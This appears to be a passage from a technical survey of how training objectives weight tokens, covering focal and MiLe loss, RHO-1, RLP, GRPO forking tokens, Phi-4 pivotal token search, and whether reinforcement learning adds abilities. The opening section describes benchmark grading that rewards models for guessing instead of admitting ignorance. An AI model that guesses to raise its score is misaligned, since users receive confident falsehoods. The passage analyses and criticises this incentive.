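Suppose a model knows the answers to 700 of 1,000 questions and has a 20% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. If it guesses whenever it doesn't know, it scores 760 on average and makes 240 false statements. If it admits that it doesn't know, it scores 700 and makes none. A developer who selects for the highest score will choose the version that guesses.

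The researchers propose stating a confidence threshold $t$ in the instructions and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for each wrong answer. At a 90% threshold, the deduction is nine points, so the guesser's score falls to −1,400 while the other model still gets 700. They want this rule in the main benchmarks because developers compete on those, and a separate hallucination test would have little influence on what developers do.

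According to this part of the argument, some hallucinations come from incentives that grading creates outside pretraining. Developers could therefore keep the same loss and the same text and still get fewer confident falsehoods by rewarding different answers afterwards. The argument includes no estimate of how many hallucinations the grading causes.

### Answers that are improbable as text

A model may also get a question wrong because the correct answer is unusual text. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), by McCoy and colleagues, examines how the accuracy of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 depends on how probable tasks and their answers are. In one task, the models swap each article in a sentence with a neighbouring word. When that is the word before, "She opened door the" becomes "She opened the door", and "She opened the door" becomes "She the opened door". Both answers follow the same rule, but only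 the first is normal English.

The same kind of swap produced both the highest and the lowest accuracy, depending on the kind of output required. McCoy and colleagues conclude that the probability of the output affects accuracy more than that of the input. Part of the difference arose because one kind of scrambled sentence was harder to process than another.

When a rule fully determines the answer, a model that has only partly learned the rule may still treat it as mere evidence, favouring the right answer by, say, 100 to 1. If a wrong answer is 1,000 times as common in text as the right one, the model will prefer the wrong answer by ten to one. The same thing could happen with a prescription if a patient needs an unusual dose of a drug that nearly everyone takes at the standard dose. The mistake would be hard to notice because the wrong dose looks more normal than the right one.

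GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are old models, and the effect may be smaller in newer ones. Writing out intermediate steps should help, since each step can be ordinary text even when the final answer isn't.

Weighting every token equally contributes more to this failure than to any of the others. The immediate cause is that some tasks and answers are rare in the training data. But with equal weights, a model can keep improving on common text while a rare rule remains only partly learned. More examples of the rule, or more weight on the existing ones, would give the model stronger evidence against the familiar answer.

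## Giving some tokens more weight during pretraining

A developer can set the weights $w_i$ in the training loss to values other than 1, but it is hard to decide which tokens should count for more. Nobody can label a trillion tokens by hand, so most methods calculate the weights from a model's predictions, and those weights may have little to do with what people value.

### Choosing data is choosing weights

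Showing a text more often has the same effect as raising its weight, so Helm and colleagues describe token weighting as a form of data selection, in which a weight of zero drops a token. The case for equal weights assumes unlimited data, but training data is finite. Helm and colleagues attribute much of the progress in modern models to better choices of text. Developers now routinely include computer code, for example, because it improves reasoning.

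Developers can also change the mixture late in pretraining, in a stage called mid-training. In *Diversity or Precision?*, researchers at the Chinese company Tencent first trained on 500 billion tokens, mostly general knowledge, and then on 100 billion tokens with a much larger share of reasoning material. Developers who do this have decided that a worked proof is worth more than a celebrity profile, even though the loss still weights every token equally.

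But data selection can't give extra weight to individual tokens. Suppose a 200-token medical note contains one token that gives the dose. Showing the note ten times gives the dose ten times the weight, but does the same for the other 199 tokens. A developer can't repeat the dose alone either, because repeating or deleting single tokens would break the meaning of the text, as Su, Wu and colleagues note in *MiLe Loss* (2023). Giving the dose more weight in the loss avoids this problem because the model still receives the whole note unchanged.

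Such a weight distorts the model's probabilities if it depends on which token actually comes next, as in the "Kenya" example, because the true probabilities then no longer give the lowest loss. If the weight depends only on the preceding text, the best probabilities stay the same. For example, doubling the weight after "the recommended dose is" doubles it for every possible next token, so it affects only how a limited model divides its capacity between doses and everything else.

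Selecting which tokens a model trains on can weaken a specific skill. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) tested ways to remove unwanted abilities by filtering medical content out of pretraining data. Filtering individual tokens reduced medical ability as much as filtering whole documents did, with less damage to other abilities. The effect was stronger for the largest models than for smaller ones, and was equivalent to a 7,000-fold slowdown in the largest models' training on the medical domain.

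In this experiment, people chose the subject, and a classifier that needed little compute found the tokens. A developer could presumably use a similar classifier to give medical tokens more weight. But removing nearly all the text about a subject is a far bigger change than doubling its weight, so the benefit of extra weight could be much smaller than the harm from filtering.

### Weighting by difficulty

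The simplest automatic rule gives more weight to tokens that the model predicts badly. Su and colleagues proposed this to counter the dominance of common words. The 135 most frequent words make up half of the Brown Corpus, a standard collection of about a million words of English. A LLaMA model with 6.7 billion parameters had a perplexity of about 4 on common tokens and about 16 on the rarest.

They began with focal loss, which other researchers had designed for detecting objects in images. If $p$ is the probability of the true token, the loss is

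$$-(1-p)^{\gamma}\log p,$$

where $\gamma \geq 0$ sets the strength of the weighting, and $\gamma = 0$ gives ordinary cross-entropy. With $\gamma = 1$, a token that the model predicts with 98% confidence gets a weight of 0.02. Ordinary training already has a small gradient on such tokens, 0.02 in size, and focal loss reduces it to about 0.0008.

Focal loss can give a high weight to a token that isn't difficult but has several reasonable alternatives. After "I like playing", a good model might give "basketball" a probability of only 18% because "football" and "golf" also fit, and focal loss then gives "basketball" a high weight. Focal loss also distorts probabilities. In the earlier example where writers continue with "rainy" three times in four, the model with the lowest focal loss at $\gamma = 1$ gives "rainy" a probability of about 65% instead of 75%.

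MiLe Loss measures difficulty by the spread of the model's whole prediction instead of the probability of one token. The weight is

$$\left(1 - \sum_j p_j \log p_j\right)^{\gamma},$$

where $p_j$ is the probability of vocabulary entry $j$. The sum, with its minus sign, is the entropy of the prediction, which is zero when the model is certain and largest when every token looks equally likely. With $\gamma = 1$ and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the weight ranges from 1 to about 11.4.

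This is a better measure of uncertainty, but it doesn't measure salience. If a model gives two doses equal probability, the entropy is 0.69 and the weight is 1.7. If it gives six sports equal probability, the weight is 2.8, so the harmless choice of sport counts for more than the dangerous choice of dose. Each digit of a random serial number gets a weight of 3.3 however long training lasts, because the digit can't be predicted. Su and colleagues warn that too much noisy text could make their method backfire.

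The MiLe Loss experiments used models with 468 million, 1.2 billion and 6.7 billion parameters, trained on 100 billion tokens. With five examples in the prompt, the largest model averaged 59.7% on eight common-sense tests with MiLe Loss, 58.7% with cross-entropy and 58.5% with focal loss. About half of the one-point gain over cross-entropy came from LAMBADA, which tests predicting a passage's final word. Accuracy there rose from 54.0% to 58.2%, which modestly supports the method for tasks with one critical token. On TriviaQA, with no examples in the prompt, the score rose from 17.1% to 20.6%.

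The better test scores came with a slightly worse average loss. Perplexity on held-out text was 5.49 with MiLe Loss and 5.47 with cross-entropy, because the model predicted rare tokens better and common ones very slightly worse. Raising $\gamma$ to 5 increased perplexity to 6.32, and large values of $\gamma$ also hurt test scores.

Su and colleagues then trained the largest models on another 100 billion tokens to see whether the advantage would last. With five examples in the prompt, it grew from 1.0 to 1.3 points, which they present as evidence that longer training increases the benefit. With one example, however, it shrank from 0.7 to 0.3 points.

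### Using a second model to choose tokens

In *RHO-1*, Lin, Gou and colleagues (2024) tried to separate tokens that are hard but learnable from those that are unpredictable. They first continued training TinyLlama, an open model with 1.1 billion parameters, on 15 billion tokens of mathematical web pages, and measured its loss on about 320,000 held-out tokens at regular intervals.

| How the loss changed during training | Share of tokens |
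|---|---|
| Low throughout | 51% |
| High, then low | 26% |
| Low, then high | 12% |
| High throughout | 11% |

Only about a quarter of the tokens improved substantially. The model had mostly learned the largest group before this training began, and many of the tokens that stayed difficult were probably unpredictable. The 12% that got worse are consistent with the interference between tokens that Mircea and colleagues measured. These percentages come from one small model that had already trained on general text, so a model at the start of pretraining would probably have many more tokens left to learn.

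Their method, selective language modeling, has three steps:

1. Train a reference model on a small collection of high-quality text.
2. For each token $x_i$ in the main training text, calculate the excess loss, $\mathcal{L}_{\theta}(x_i) - \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{RM}}(x_i)$, which is the loss of the model in training minus the loss of the reference model.
3. Train only on the tokens with the highest excess loss, giving the others a weight of zero.

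In the main mathematical experiments, the smaller model trained on the highest-scoring 60% of tokens and a seven-billion-parameter model on the highest-scoring 70%. Both models still received the remaining tokens as context. The example below uses invented numbers to show how the score works and how it can fail.

| Token | Loss of the model in training | Loss of the reference model | Excess loss |
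|---|---|---|---|
| A common word already learned | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| A digit of a random serial number | 2.3 | 2.3 | 0 |
| A step in a calculation | 3.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| The dose of a drug missing from the reference text | 5.0 | 5.0 | 0 |

The method correctly skips the common word and the random digit and trains on the calculation. But it wrongly skips the dose, because the reference model can't distinguish noise from a fact that was missing from its training text. Developers set the priorities by choosing the reference text, so anything they forget to include may get less weight in the main training.

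Lin and colleagues compared selective training with ordinary training on the same web pages. They reported that selective training raised average accuracy on nine mathematics tests from 21.6% to 38.1% for the smaller model and from 55.8% to 66.2% for the larger one. It also reached the accuracy of ordinary training five to ten times faster. The larger model, trained on 15 billion tokens, came close to DeepSeekMath, which averaged 68.4% after training on 500 billion.

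Some of this gain may come from indirect access to better data, through the reference model, rather than from token selection. The reference model had trained on half a billion tokens of curated mathematics, some of them written by GPT models, while the ordinary models had trained only on the web pages.

In another experiment, Lin and colleagues trained the reference model on the web pages themselves and selected tokens using only that model's loss and uncertainty. The average score on a smaller set of tests rose by at most 3.3 points. This suggests that much of the 16.5-point gain came from the curated text, though the experiment also changed the scoring rule.

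The method also worked well outside mathematics. The researchers trained TinyLlama on 80 billion tokens of general text, code and mathematics, using a reference model trained mainly on questions and instructions with good answers. Selective training raised the average score on 15 tests by 6.8 points. The largest gains, of more than ten points, were in code and mathematics. This fits the argument about critical tokens, because answers in these areas often depend on a few exact tokens.

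In the mathematical experiments, however, the model quickly specialised in the reference model's subject, and its loss on the tokens that the method skipped rose significantly. That is a reasonable trade-off for a mathematics model, but a general assistant trained this way could lose knowledge that the reference text didn't cover.

### Weighting words that depend on distant text

Helm and colleagues also compare two sets of predictions, but they look for tokens that depend on distant context. One set comes from a model that can read up to 32,000 tokens of context, and the other from a model limited to a much shorter context. A token's score is the absolute difference between the log probabilities that the two models assign to it.

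In the García Márquez phrase, the character Melquíades reappears after an absence of about 10,000 tokens. The loss on "Mel" is 4.84 with the short context and 3.76 with the long one, so its score is 1.08, the highest in the phrase. Tokens score low when the longer context barely helps, whether they are hard to predict, like "One" (0.14), or easy, like "ades" (0.01). However, "prints" scores 1.00 and the apostrophe after the name scores 0.68, so the method gives extra weight to some tokens that few readers would consider important.

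The researchers used these scores while extending the context of Meta's Llama-3 8B from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens. In the table, "sparse" weighting drops the lowest-scoring tokens and counts the rest equally, while "dense" weights vary continuously. The short-context predictions came either from a frozen copy of the original model or from the model being trained, with its context shortened. LongBench and RULER test how well a model uses long documents, and MMLU tests its knowledge with short exam questions.

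| Weights | Short-context model | LongBench | RULER | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | none | 44.4 | 89.9 | 63.4 |
| Sparse | model in training | 46.5 | 90.4 | 60.2 |
| Dense | model in training | 45.1 | 90.1 | 62.9 |
| Sparse | frozen copy | 45.1 | 90.4 | 63.7 |
| Dense | frozen copy | 43.9 | 90.3 | 63.1 |

The setting with the best long-document scores also lowered MMLU scores the most. Only sparse weights with a frozen copy beat equal weights on all three, and by less than a point each. Developers can therefore improve long-document results by weighting for them, but the gains are small and sensitive to details.

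### Reshaping the reward for the right token

*Diversity or Precision?* starts from its description of cross-entropy as a reward of $1/p$ for producing the true token, where $p$ is that token's probability. The researchers change this reward to

$$r = \left(\frac{1}{p}\right)^{(1-p)^{\beta}}.$$

Setting $\beta$ to zero gives ordinary training. A negative $\beta$ raises the reward, which concentrates probability on the true token, and a positive $\beta$ leaves the predictions more spread out. The paper shows that this is the same as giving the token a weight of

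$$w = p^{\,1-(1-p)^{\beta}}.$$

With the negative value the researchers used, −0.25, the weight is about 1.01 at a probability of 1%, peaks at about 1.14 near 55%, and falls to about 1.02 at 99%. Unlike focal loss, this gives the most weight to tokens the model is already close to getting right, which may be where extra weight is most useful for a critical token. They also tried penalising every wrong token outside the model's 100 most likely guesses.

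They trained dense models with one and four billion parameters and mixture-of-experts models with up to 20 billion, of which about one billion were active for each token. Perplexity was similar under all the settings. Changing the reward did not improve results at one billion parameters, where the test average was 31.4% for $\beta = -0.25$ and 31.6% for ordinary training. In larger models, the two settings that favoured precision did better as training went on.

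In the four- and ten-billion-parameter models, concentrated predictions led to better mathematics results after reinforcement learning than spread-out ones did. Concentrated predictions also gave better coverage, measured by Pass@64, in mathematics and programming before that stage. These results are surprising because one might expect a model with more varied predictions to be a better starting point for reinforcement learning, since it tries more things.

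This seems to conflict with the graph experiment, in which Chen and colleagues found that fitting the common rule more closely made coverage worse. Both results can hold if the extra concentration took probability mostly from useless tokens in the Tencent models, but from a rule that was sometimes right in the graph experiment. A more varied model isn't necessarily more likely to produce a correct answer.

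### Reasoning before each prediction

A developer can let the model think before making a prediction, instead of changing the prediction's weight. In *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (2025), Dong, Dong and colleagues have the model write out its reasoning and then predict how a passage continues. The reward is 1 if the prediction exactly matches the start of the true continuation and stops at the end of a token, and 0 otherwise. The model makes eight attempts at each chosen position, and training makes the successful lines of reasoning more likely.

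This reward doesn't encourage calibrated predictions. If "rainy" is right three times in four, a model that always answers "rainy" gets an average reward of 0.75, while one that answers in proportion to the true frequencies gets 0.625. The method is better suited to text with one right continuation. Dong and colleagues used 4,428 competition mathematics problems with solutions, and first used a small model to remove the tokens that were easy to predict.

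Accuracy on the hardest held-out tokens rose from 20.4% with ordinary prediction to 23.8% with reasoning. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam, accuracy rose from 68.9% to 71.1%. On a separate set of reasoning questions, accuracy started at 51.2%. It rose to 56.3% with the new method but fell to 10.7% with continued ordinary next-token training on the same training problems.

Despite its name, the experiment started from a 14-billion-parameter model that had already learned to reason from the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, rather than pretraining one from scratch. It therefore shows that a reasoning model can improve with further training on ordinary text, but not that the method could replace the first stage of training.

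Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, a paper from NVIDIA and several universities, apply a similar idea to base models. Their reward measures how much a line of reasoning $c$ raises the probability of the true next token $x_t$:

$$r(c) = \log p_{\theta}(x_t \mid x_{<t}, c) - \log \bar{p}_{\phi}(x_t \mid x_{<t}).$$

Here $x_{<t}$ is the preceding text, $p_\theta$ is the model's probability after reasoning, and $\bar{p}_\phi$ is the probability from a slowly updated copy that answers without reasoning. If reasoning raises the probability of the right dose from 10% to 40%, the reward is $\log 4$, or about 1.39. If reasoning can't improve the prediction, as with a random digit, the average reward is at most zero. Unpredictable text therefore gets no bonus, although it would under focal loss or MiLe Loss.

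The reward still doesn't depend on how important a token is. Reasoning that raises the probability of a minor character's surname from 1% to 4% also earns 1.39. The researchers prove that the expected reward equals the reduction in cross-entropy from the reasoning, so the method still weights all tokens equally and changes how much computation the model can use for each prediction.

That takes a lot of computation. For each position, the model writes 16 lines of reasoning of up to 2,048 tokens each, so it may generate 32,768 tokens to learn from one. Limiting the reasoning to 64 tokens cut the average score from 42.2% at full length to 11.5%. The researchers applied the reward to only one random token per document.

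They compared RLP with ordinary continued pretraining on a Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters. The ordinary run used six billion tokens and RLP used 170 million, but both took the same amount of computation. Ordinary pretraining averaged 38.0% on mathematics and science tests, and RLP averaged 43.4%. RLP averaged 42.9% and the method of Dong and colleagues averaged 35.7% when both used the same number of rewarded tokens and the same amount of computation. Plain web pages worked nearly as well as curated reasoning text, which suggests that ordinary text contains many places where thinking helps.

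Other researchers have changed what the model predicts and how it reasons. *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (2025) rewards a model for predicting the next segment of a text instead of the next token. *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (2026) first trains the model to imitate a teacher's reasoning about pretraining text, then uses reinforcement learning to improve the reasoning the model writes before continuing a passage. The survey *The Latent Space* (2026) describes LoopRPT, which applies such rewards to reasoning in the network's internal states instead of in words. The survey calls rewards during pretraining a "nascent thread" of research.

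### Whether the gains last

Developers usually train a base model further, so an early advantage is useful only if it remains after that training. The table shows the advantage over ordinary training, in percentage points, for the two methods with the largest reported gains. RHO-1's further training taught the models to solve problems by writing programs, while RLP's further training combined worked examples with rewards for correct answers.

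| Method and model size | Test | Before further training | After further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| RHO-1, 1.1 billion parameters | MATH | 11.6 | 2.2 |
| RHO-1, 7 billion | MATH | 8.8 | 3.4 |
| RLP, 1.7 billion | Mathematics and science average | 5.2 | 2.6 |
| RLP, 12 billion | Mathematics and science average | 18.5 | 2.8 |

RLP's advantage over ordinary training shrank in both models after post-training, although Hatamizadeh and colleagues write that its benefits "compound" with post-training. Much of the early gain probably came from things that later training would have taught anyway, such as the habit of reasoning before answering. An advantage of two or three points can still be valuable, but for the 12-billion-parameter model, whether RLP was ahead depends on how the researchers measured it. On the science tests, RLP led 64.5% to 58.9% when the models always chose the most likely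 token, but trailed 64.8% to 66.9% when they sampled their answers.

Nobody can yet extrapolate these results confidently to much larger models. RHO-1's advantage over ordinary training was smaller at seven billion parameters than at one billion, as one would expect if larger models have more capacity to learn rare skills when all tokens are weighted equally. But the precision settings in *Diversity or Precision?* and Rathi and Radford's filtering both worked better in larger models. The experiments differ in much more than model size, so they don't establish a common trend.

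Published accounts of large commercial models document one form of weighting, the choice of data mixture. GPT-3's training data, for example, oversampled Wikipedia. There is much less evidence that such models used explicit token weights. Researchers at Microsoft, Tencent and NVIDIA have tested the methods described here, and NVIDIA tried RLP on a version of its Nemotron model that had already trained on 19.8 trillion tokens. These were research experiments, so they don't show whether any of today's leading models trained with unequal token weights or with rewards for reasoning about pretraining text.

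## Training on outcomes after pretraining, and what current systems can do

Developers of today's assistants mostly address the equal-weights objection after pretraining. They have the model write whole answers and reward the good ones, so a token's importance depends on how it affects the result.

### From matching text to earning reward

Izzo (2026), in *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions*, writes out the pretraining objective, which in simpler notation is

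$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(c,w)\sim \mathcal{D}}\left[-\log p_\theta(w\mid c)\right],$$

where $c$ is a passage from the training text $\mathcal{D}$ and $w$ is the token that follows it. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, write the reinforcement-learning objective as

$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim \mathcal{Q}}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim \pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\left[r(x,y)\right],$$

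where $x$ is now a question from a collection $\mathcal{Q}$, $y$ is an answer that the model writes, and the reward $r$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.

In the second formula the model writes the text itself, so it is trained to continue after its own mistakes, which teacher forcing never requires. The reward also depends on the whole answer, so a fluent proof with one false step may get no more reward than gibberish, even though its average loss would be very low.

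Training on outcomes also changes what the best possible model is, so it can fix faults that no reduction in the prediction loss would remove. A perfect predictor repeats an outdated drug dose as often as its training text does, but a model that maximises reward for correct doses never gives it.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare answers, and developers train a second model to predict which ones people prefer. Those predictions supply the reward. In mathematics and programming, a computer can often check the answer directly, and researchers call rewards based on such checks verifiable rewards. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, lists test pass rates and the validity of proofs as examples. It gives automatic checking as one reason reinforcement learning became central to reasoning systems such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1.

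Training can therefore reward what people value only to the extent that somebody can judge or check it. No program can tell whether a treatment plan suits a particular patient. Even in mathematics, checking the final answer also rewards correct answers reached by invalid reasoning. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) gave small models additional credit for correct intermediate steps on artificial arithmetic problems. First-attempt accuracy rose by 4–5% on problems longer than any in pretraining.

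Developers can also reward a model for admitting ignorance. The *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024) describes a 14-billion-parameter model from Microsoft that learned during post-training to decline more of the questions in SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions it rarely answered correctly. The finished model scored lower on that test than the base model, but its developers considered its behaviour better. Kalai and colleagues' complaint about grading applies here, since a team that cared only about the benchmark would have kept the model that guessed more often.

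### Equal credit within an answer

Rewarding whole answers brings back a form of uniform weighting. The gradient of the expected reward is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\right],$$

so every token of a successful answer gets the same coefficient. GRPO, a widely used method, samples a group of answers to each question and replaces the reward of answer $i$ with its advantage,

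$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i-\bar{r}}{\sigma_r},$$

where $\bar{r}$ and $\sigma_r$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. If one answer in eight is right, its advantage is 2.65 and that of each wrong answer is −0.38. All 5,000 tokens of the right answer then get the coefficient 2.65, including the commas and any false start from which the model recovered.

Over many answers, this matters less than it does in pretraining. A harmless synonym appears in both right and wrong answers, so the updates that raise and lower its probability largely cancel. But these updates still add noise, and a method that could identify the critical tokens should learn faster.

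Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, looked for those tokens by measuring the entropy of a model's prediction at each position. They collected over a million tokens of reasoning that Alibaba's open model Qwen3-8B wrote in response to problems from AIME, a mathematics competition for American school students. At half of the positions, the entropy was below 0.01, meaning the model was nearly certain of the next token. It exceeded 0.672 at only 20% of positions; an even choice between two tokens has an entropy of about 0.69. Words such as "however", "suppose" and "since" had high entropy on average, while word endings and pieces of formulas had low entropy. The researchers call the uncertain positions forking tokens because different lines of reasoning start there.

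They then trained three Qwen3 base models with reinforcement learning, using gradients from either all tokens or only the 20% with the highest entropy. The table shows percent accuracy, averaged over 16 answers per question.

| Parameters | Six mathematics tests, all tokens | Six tests, top fifth | AIME 2025, all tokens | AIME 2025, top fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 53.7 | 54.2 | 25.4 | 26.3 |
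| 14 billion | 61.4 | 64.4 | 38.1 | 42.9 |
| 32 billion | 66.6 | 70.7 | 45.6 | 56.7 |

Dropping 80% of the tokens didn't hurt any of the three averages, and it helped the larger models. When the researchers instead trained the smallest model on only the dropped 80%, its performance fell substantially. The largest gain was on AIME 2025, but that test has only 30 problems, so the gain is less impressive than it looks. Models trained on forking tokens also wrote longer answers, by 61% on average at 14 billion parameters. Length can't fully explain the gains, though, because the 8-billion-parameter model's answers grew by 37% and its scores barely improved.

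The results outside the Qwen family are weaker. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B initially got only about 1% of the training problems right, so Wang and colleagues had to train it on solutions from a Qwen model before reinforcement learning. The forking-token version then did better, but both versions scored so low that they consider the comparison less convincing.

Entropy measures the model's uncertainty, so it has the same weakness here as in MiLe Loss. The reward partly compensates, because the updates on harmless choices cancel out. This doesn't help with tokens the model gets confidently wrong. Their low entropy excludes them from the selected fifth, and the model would seldom sample the right alternatives anyway.

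### Finding the tokens that decide the answer

The developers of Phi-4 measured importance directly. For each point in an answer, they estimated the probability of eventual success,

$$p(\text{success}\mid t_1,\dots,t_i),$$

by having the model finish the answer many times from there and checking the results. A token that changes this probability sharply is "pivotal". Checking every token this way would be expensive, so their method, pivotal token search, splits the answer into segments, discards any segment across which the probability hardly changes, and keeps dividing the rest until it reaches single tokens.

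In the *Phi-4 Technical Report*'s main example, GPT-4o starts with a 31% chance of solving a mathematics problem. Success becomes likely after it writes "negative", which had a probability of 0.31, compared with 0.66 for "product". Its chances fall again when it later opens a bracket with "a", which had a probability of 0.12, compared with 0.88 for "b". Many other tokens in the solution were improbable but made no difference to the result.

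If this solution ended correctly and a developer trained a model on all of it as an example of good work, the training would strongly encourage the harmful "a", because improbable tokens get the largest gradients. Selecting tokens by entropy might also go wrong. The listed probabilities imply an entropy of roughly 0.74 at "negative" but only 0.37 at "a", so the 0.672 cut-off from the Qwen experiment would have kept "negative" and dropped "a". That cut-off comes from another model, but the calculation shows that a token can be critical even when the model isn't very uncertain about it.

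For each pivotal token, Phi-4's developers made a training pair from two possible next tokens after the same text, one that raises the chance of success and one that lowers it. They trained the model on these pairs with direct preference optimisation, which makes a preferred continuation more likely relative to a rejected one. A second stage used pairs of complete answers that GPT-4o had judged. The table shows scores with neither stage, with each alone, and with both.

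| Test | Neither | Pivotal tokens | Whole answers | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 47.3 | 53.6 | 52.4 | 56.1 |
| MATH | 77.1 | 80.5 | 77.6 | 80.4 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 79.5 | 81.6 | 81.5 | 82.6 |
| ArenaHard (open questions, with GPT-4 as judge) | 56.7 | 66.5 | 69.8 | 75.4 |

Essentially all of the improvement on MATH came from the pivotal pairs. There were about 250,000 of them, compared with about 850,000 pairs of whole answers, although finding them took a lot of sampling. The comparison is imperfect because each stage also included a little data on safety and hallucination.

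The pairs also show that which tokens are critical depends partly on the model's own weaknesses. In one case, two ways of clearing fractions from an equation were equally valid, but the model was more likely to finish correctly with one of them. Nobody reading the solution would have marked the other as a mistake, so human labels of importance would miss some critical tokens.

The method needs questions with known answers, and the developers used only those the model solved 20% to 80% of the time. Like other training on outcomes, it works best on tasks the model can already do some of the time.

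### Whether rewards add abilities

Reinforcement learning clearly improves a model's first answer. Researchers disagree about whether it lets the model solve problems the base model couldn't solve in any reasonable number of attempts.

Yue and colleagues compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and questions about images. They counted a problem as solved if any attempt succeeded. The trained models solved more problems with one attempt at each, but the base models overtook them when both were given tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a mathematics test, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about nine percentage points ahead of its trained version at 128 attempts. In one training run, the success rate on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% for a single attempt but fell for 256 attempts.

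Both changes can happen at once if the gains and losses occur on different problems. Suppose a base model solves one problem 30% of the time and another 2% of the time, and training changes these rates to 90% and 0%. Average first-attempt accuracy rises from 16% to 45%. With 256 attempts, however, the base model would almost certainly solve both problems, while the trained model would solve only the first.

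Some of a base model's successes after many attempts might also be lucky guesses, since most mathematics tests check only the final answer. To rule this out, the researchers read the model's reasoning on problems it solved less than 5% of the time. The model produced at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 such problems on GSM8K and five of six on AIME 2024. The same pattern appeared in programming, where passing every test by luck is nearly impossible.

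They conclude that reinforcement learning mostly makes the model more likely to find solutions it could already reach. The base model solved nearly all of the AIME 2024 problems that the trained model solved. It also gave the trained model's answers about as much probability as its own most likely answers, though this check covered only two problems.

Distillation, which means training on a stronger model's written reasoning, by contrast raised the success rate at every number of attempts. It normally uses the next-token loss. Learning to predict better text therefore extended what the model could do in this comparison, unlike rewarding the model's own answers.

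*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (Zhou, 2026) explains how rare solutions get lost. If all eight answers in a group are wrong, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. The first two columns below come from Zhou's calculation, and the third follows from the first.

| Base model's success rate per attempt | Chance that eight attempts all fail | Chance of a success in 256 attempts |
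|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 98.4% | 40% |
| 1% | 92.3% | 92% |
| 5% | 66.3% | over 99.9% |
| 10% | 43.0% | over 99.9% |

At a success rate of 1%, a user with 256 attempts would usually get at least one right answer, but more than nine training groups in ten would contain none. Meanwhile, updates from easier questions change the same parameters and make the model more certain in general. The rare solution may disappear before training has rewarded it often enough to keep it. Zhou points out that this problem comes from small samples, not from the objective. With exact expected rewards and a penalty for moving away from the base model, any right answer with nonzero probability would become more likely.

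Common skills can similarly crowd out rare ones in pretraining. Zhou tested a simple protection that keeps the trained model close to the base model on any question the base model failed in all eight attempts. In three training runs of a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model, this improved both first-attempt accuracy and coverage compared with ordinary GRPO. The method preserves solutions the base model already had but can't add new ones.

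### Replies from longer and better-controlled training

One reply is that the runs Yue and colleagues examined were too short. Zhang and colleagues cite ProRL, a 2025 study of prolonged reinforcement learning, which reported gains on artificial reasoning tasks that base models did badly on. Yue and colleagues left open whether a model trained for much longer would overtake the base model.

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) makes a more theoretical reply. It argues that reinforcement learning improves simple steps the model can already do, which lets it produce long solutions that were absent from the base model. Suppose the 20 critical tokens in the earlier example are steps in a proof. At a 50% success rate per step, the whole proof succeeds about one time in a million, so 256 attempts almost always fail. If practice on shorter problems raises the rate per step to 90%, the whole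 proof succeeds 12% of the time. For anyone who needs the proof, this is a new ability, even though training only made familiar steps more reliable.

The controlled study by Zhang and colleagues does the most to reconcile the two sides. They pretrained models with 100 million parameters on ten billion tokens of artificial word problems, each requiring two to ten arithmetic operations, then applied reinforcement learning at several levels of difficulty. They counted a solution as correct only if every step was correct, so lucky guesses don't affect the results.

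Reinforcement learning improved first-attempt accuracy but not Pass@128 on problems with two to ten operations, as Yue and colleagues would expect. On longer problems, the result depended on how hard the training problems were. Training on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model could sometimes solve, raised Pass@128 on those problems and on ones with 15 to 20 operations, by up to 42 points. Training on much easier or much harder problems didn't produce the same gains. Zhang and colleagues suggest that earlier studies disagreed because some used standard tests that pretraining had covered well, while others used unfamiliar tasks.

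In another of their experiments, most problems in the pretraining text were written as one kind of story, and a second kind appeared only in the simplest problems, which had two operations. When the second kind made up 0.1% of pretraining or less, reinforcement learning failed to extend the model's skill to it. At 1%, reinforcement learning succeeded even on problems with 20 operations. Pretraining on a uniform loss may therefore need to teach only the basic parts of a rare skill, which later rewards can build on.

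One percent is still a lot of data, about 100 million tokens in this experiment, and most rare drugs surely make up a far smaller share of any general corpus. A real corpus is thousands of times larger, so it might still contain enough examples, but the study didn't separate the effect of the share from the effect of the number of examples.

Developers can also add the missing material between pretraining and reinforcement learning, in a stage called mid-training. With total computation held fixed, mid-training on moderately hard problems followed by reinforcement learning beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8% on the hardest problems. The mid-training used the same next-token loss as pretraining and changed only the text. Zhang and colleagues note that differences in mid-training may explain why Qwen models respond to reinforcement learning so much better than Llama models, which would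 fit the trouble Wang and colleagues had with Llama.

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried a similar remedy on ordinary open models. For each model, they sampled 256 answers per problem to find problems it could barely solve or just failed to solve. They trained the model on a teacher's worked solutions to 20 of these problems, then applied reinforcement learning. Across five models, three such rounds raised average Pass@256 on three mathematics tests by 9.8 points over the base models. Plain reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points.

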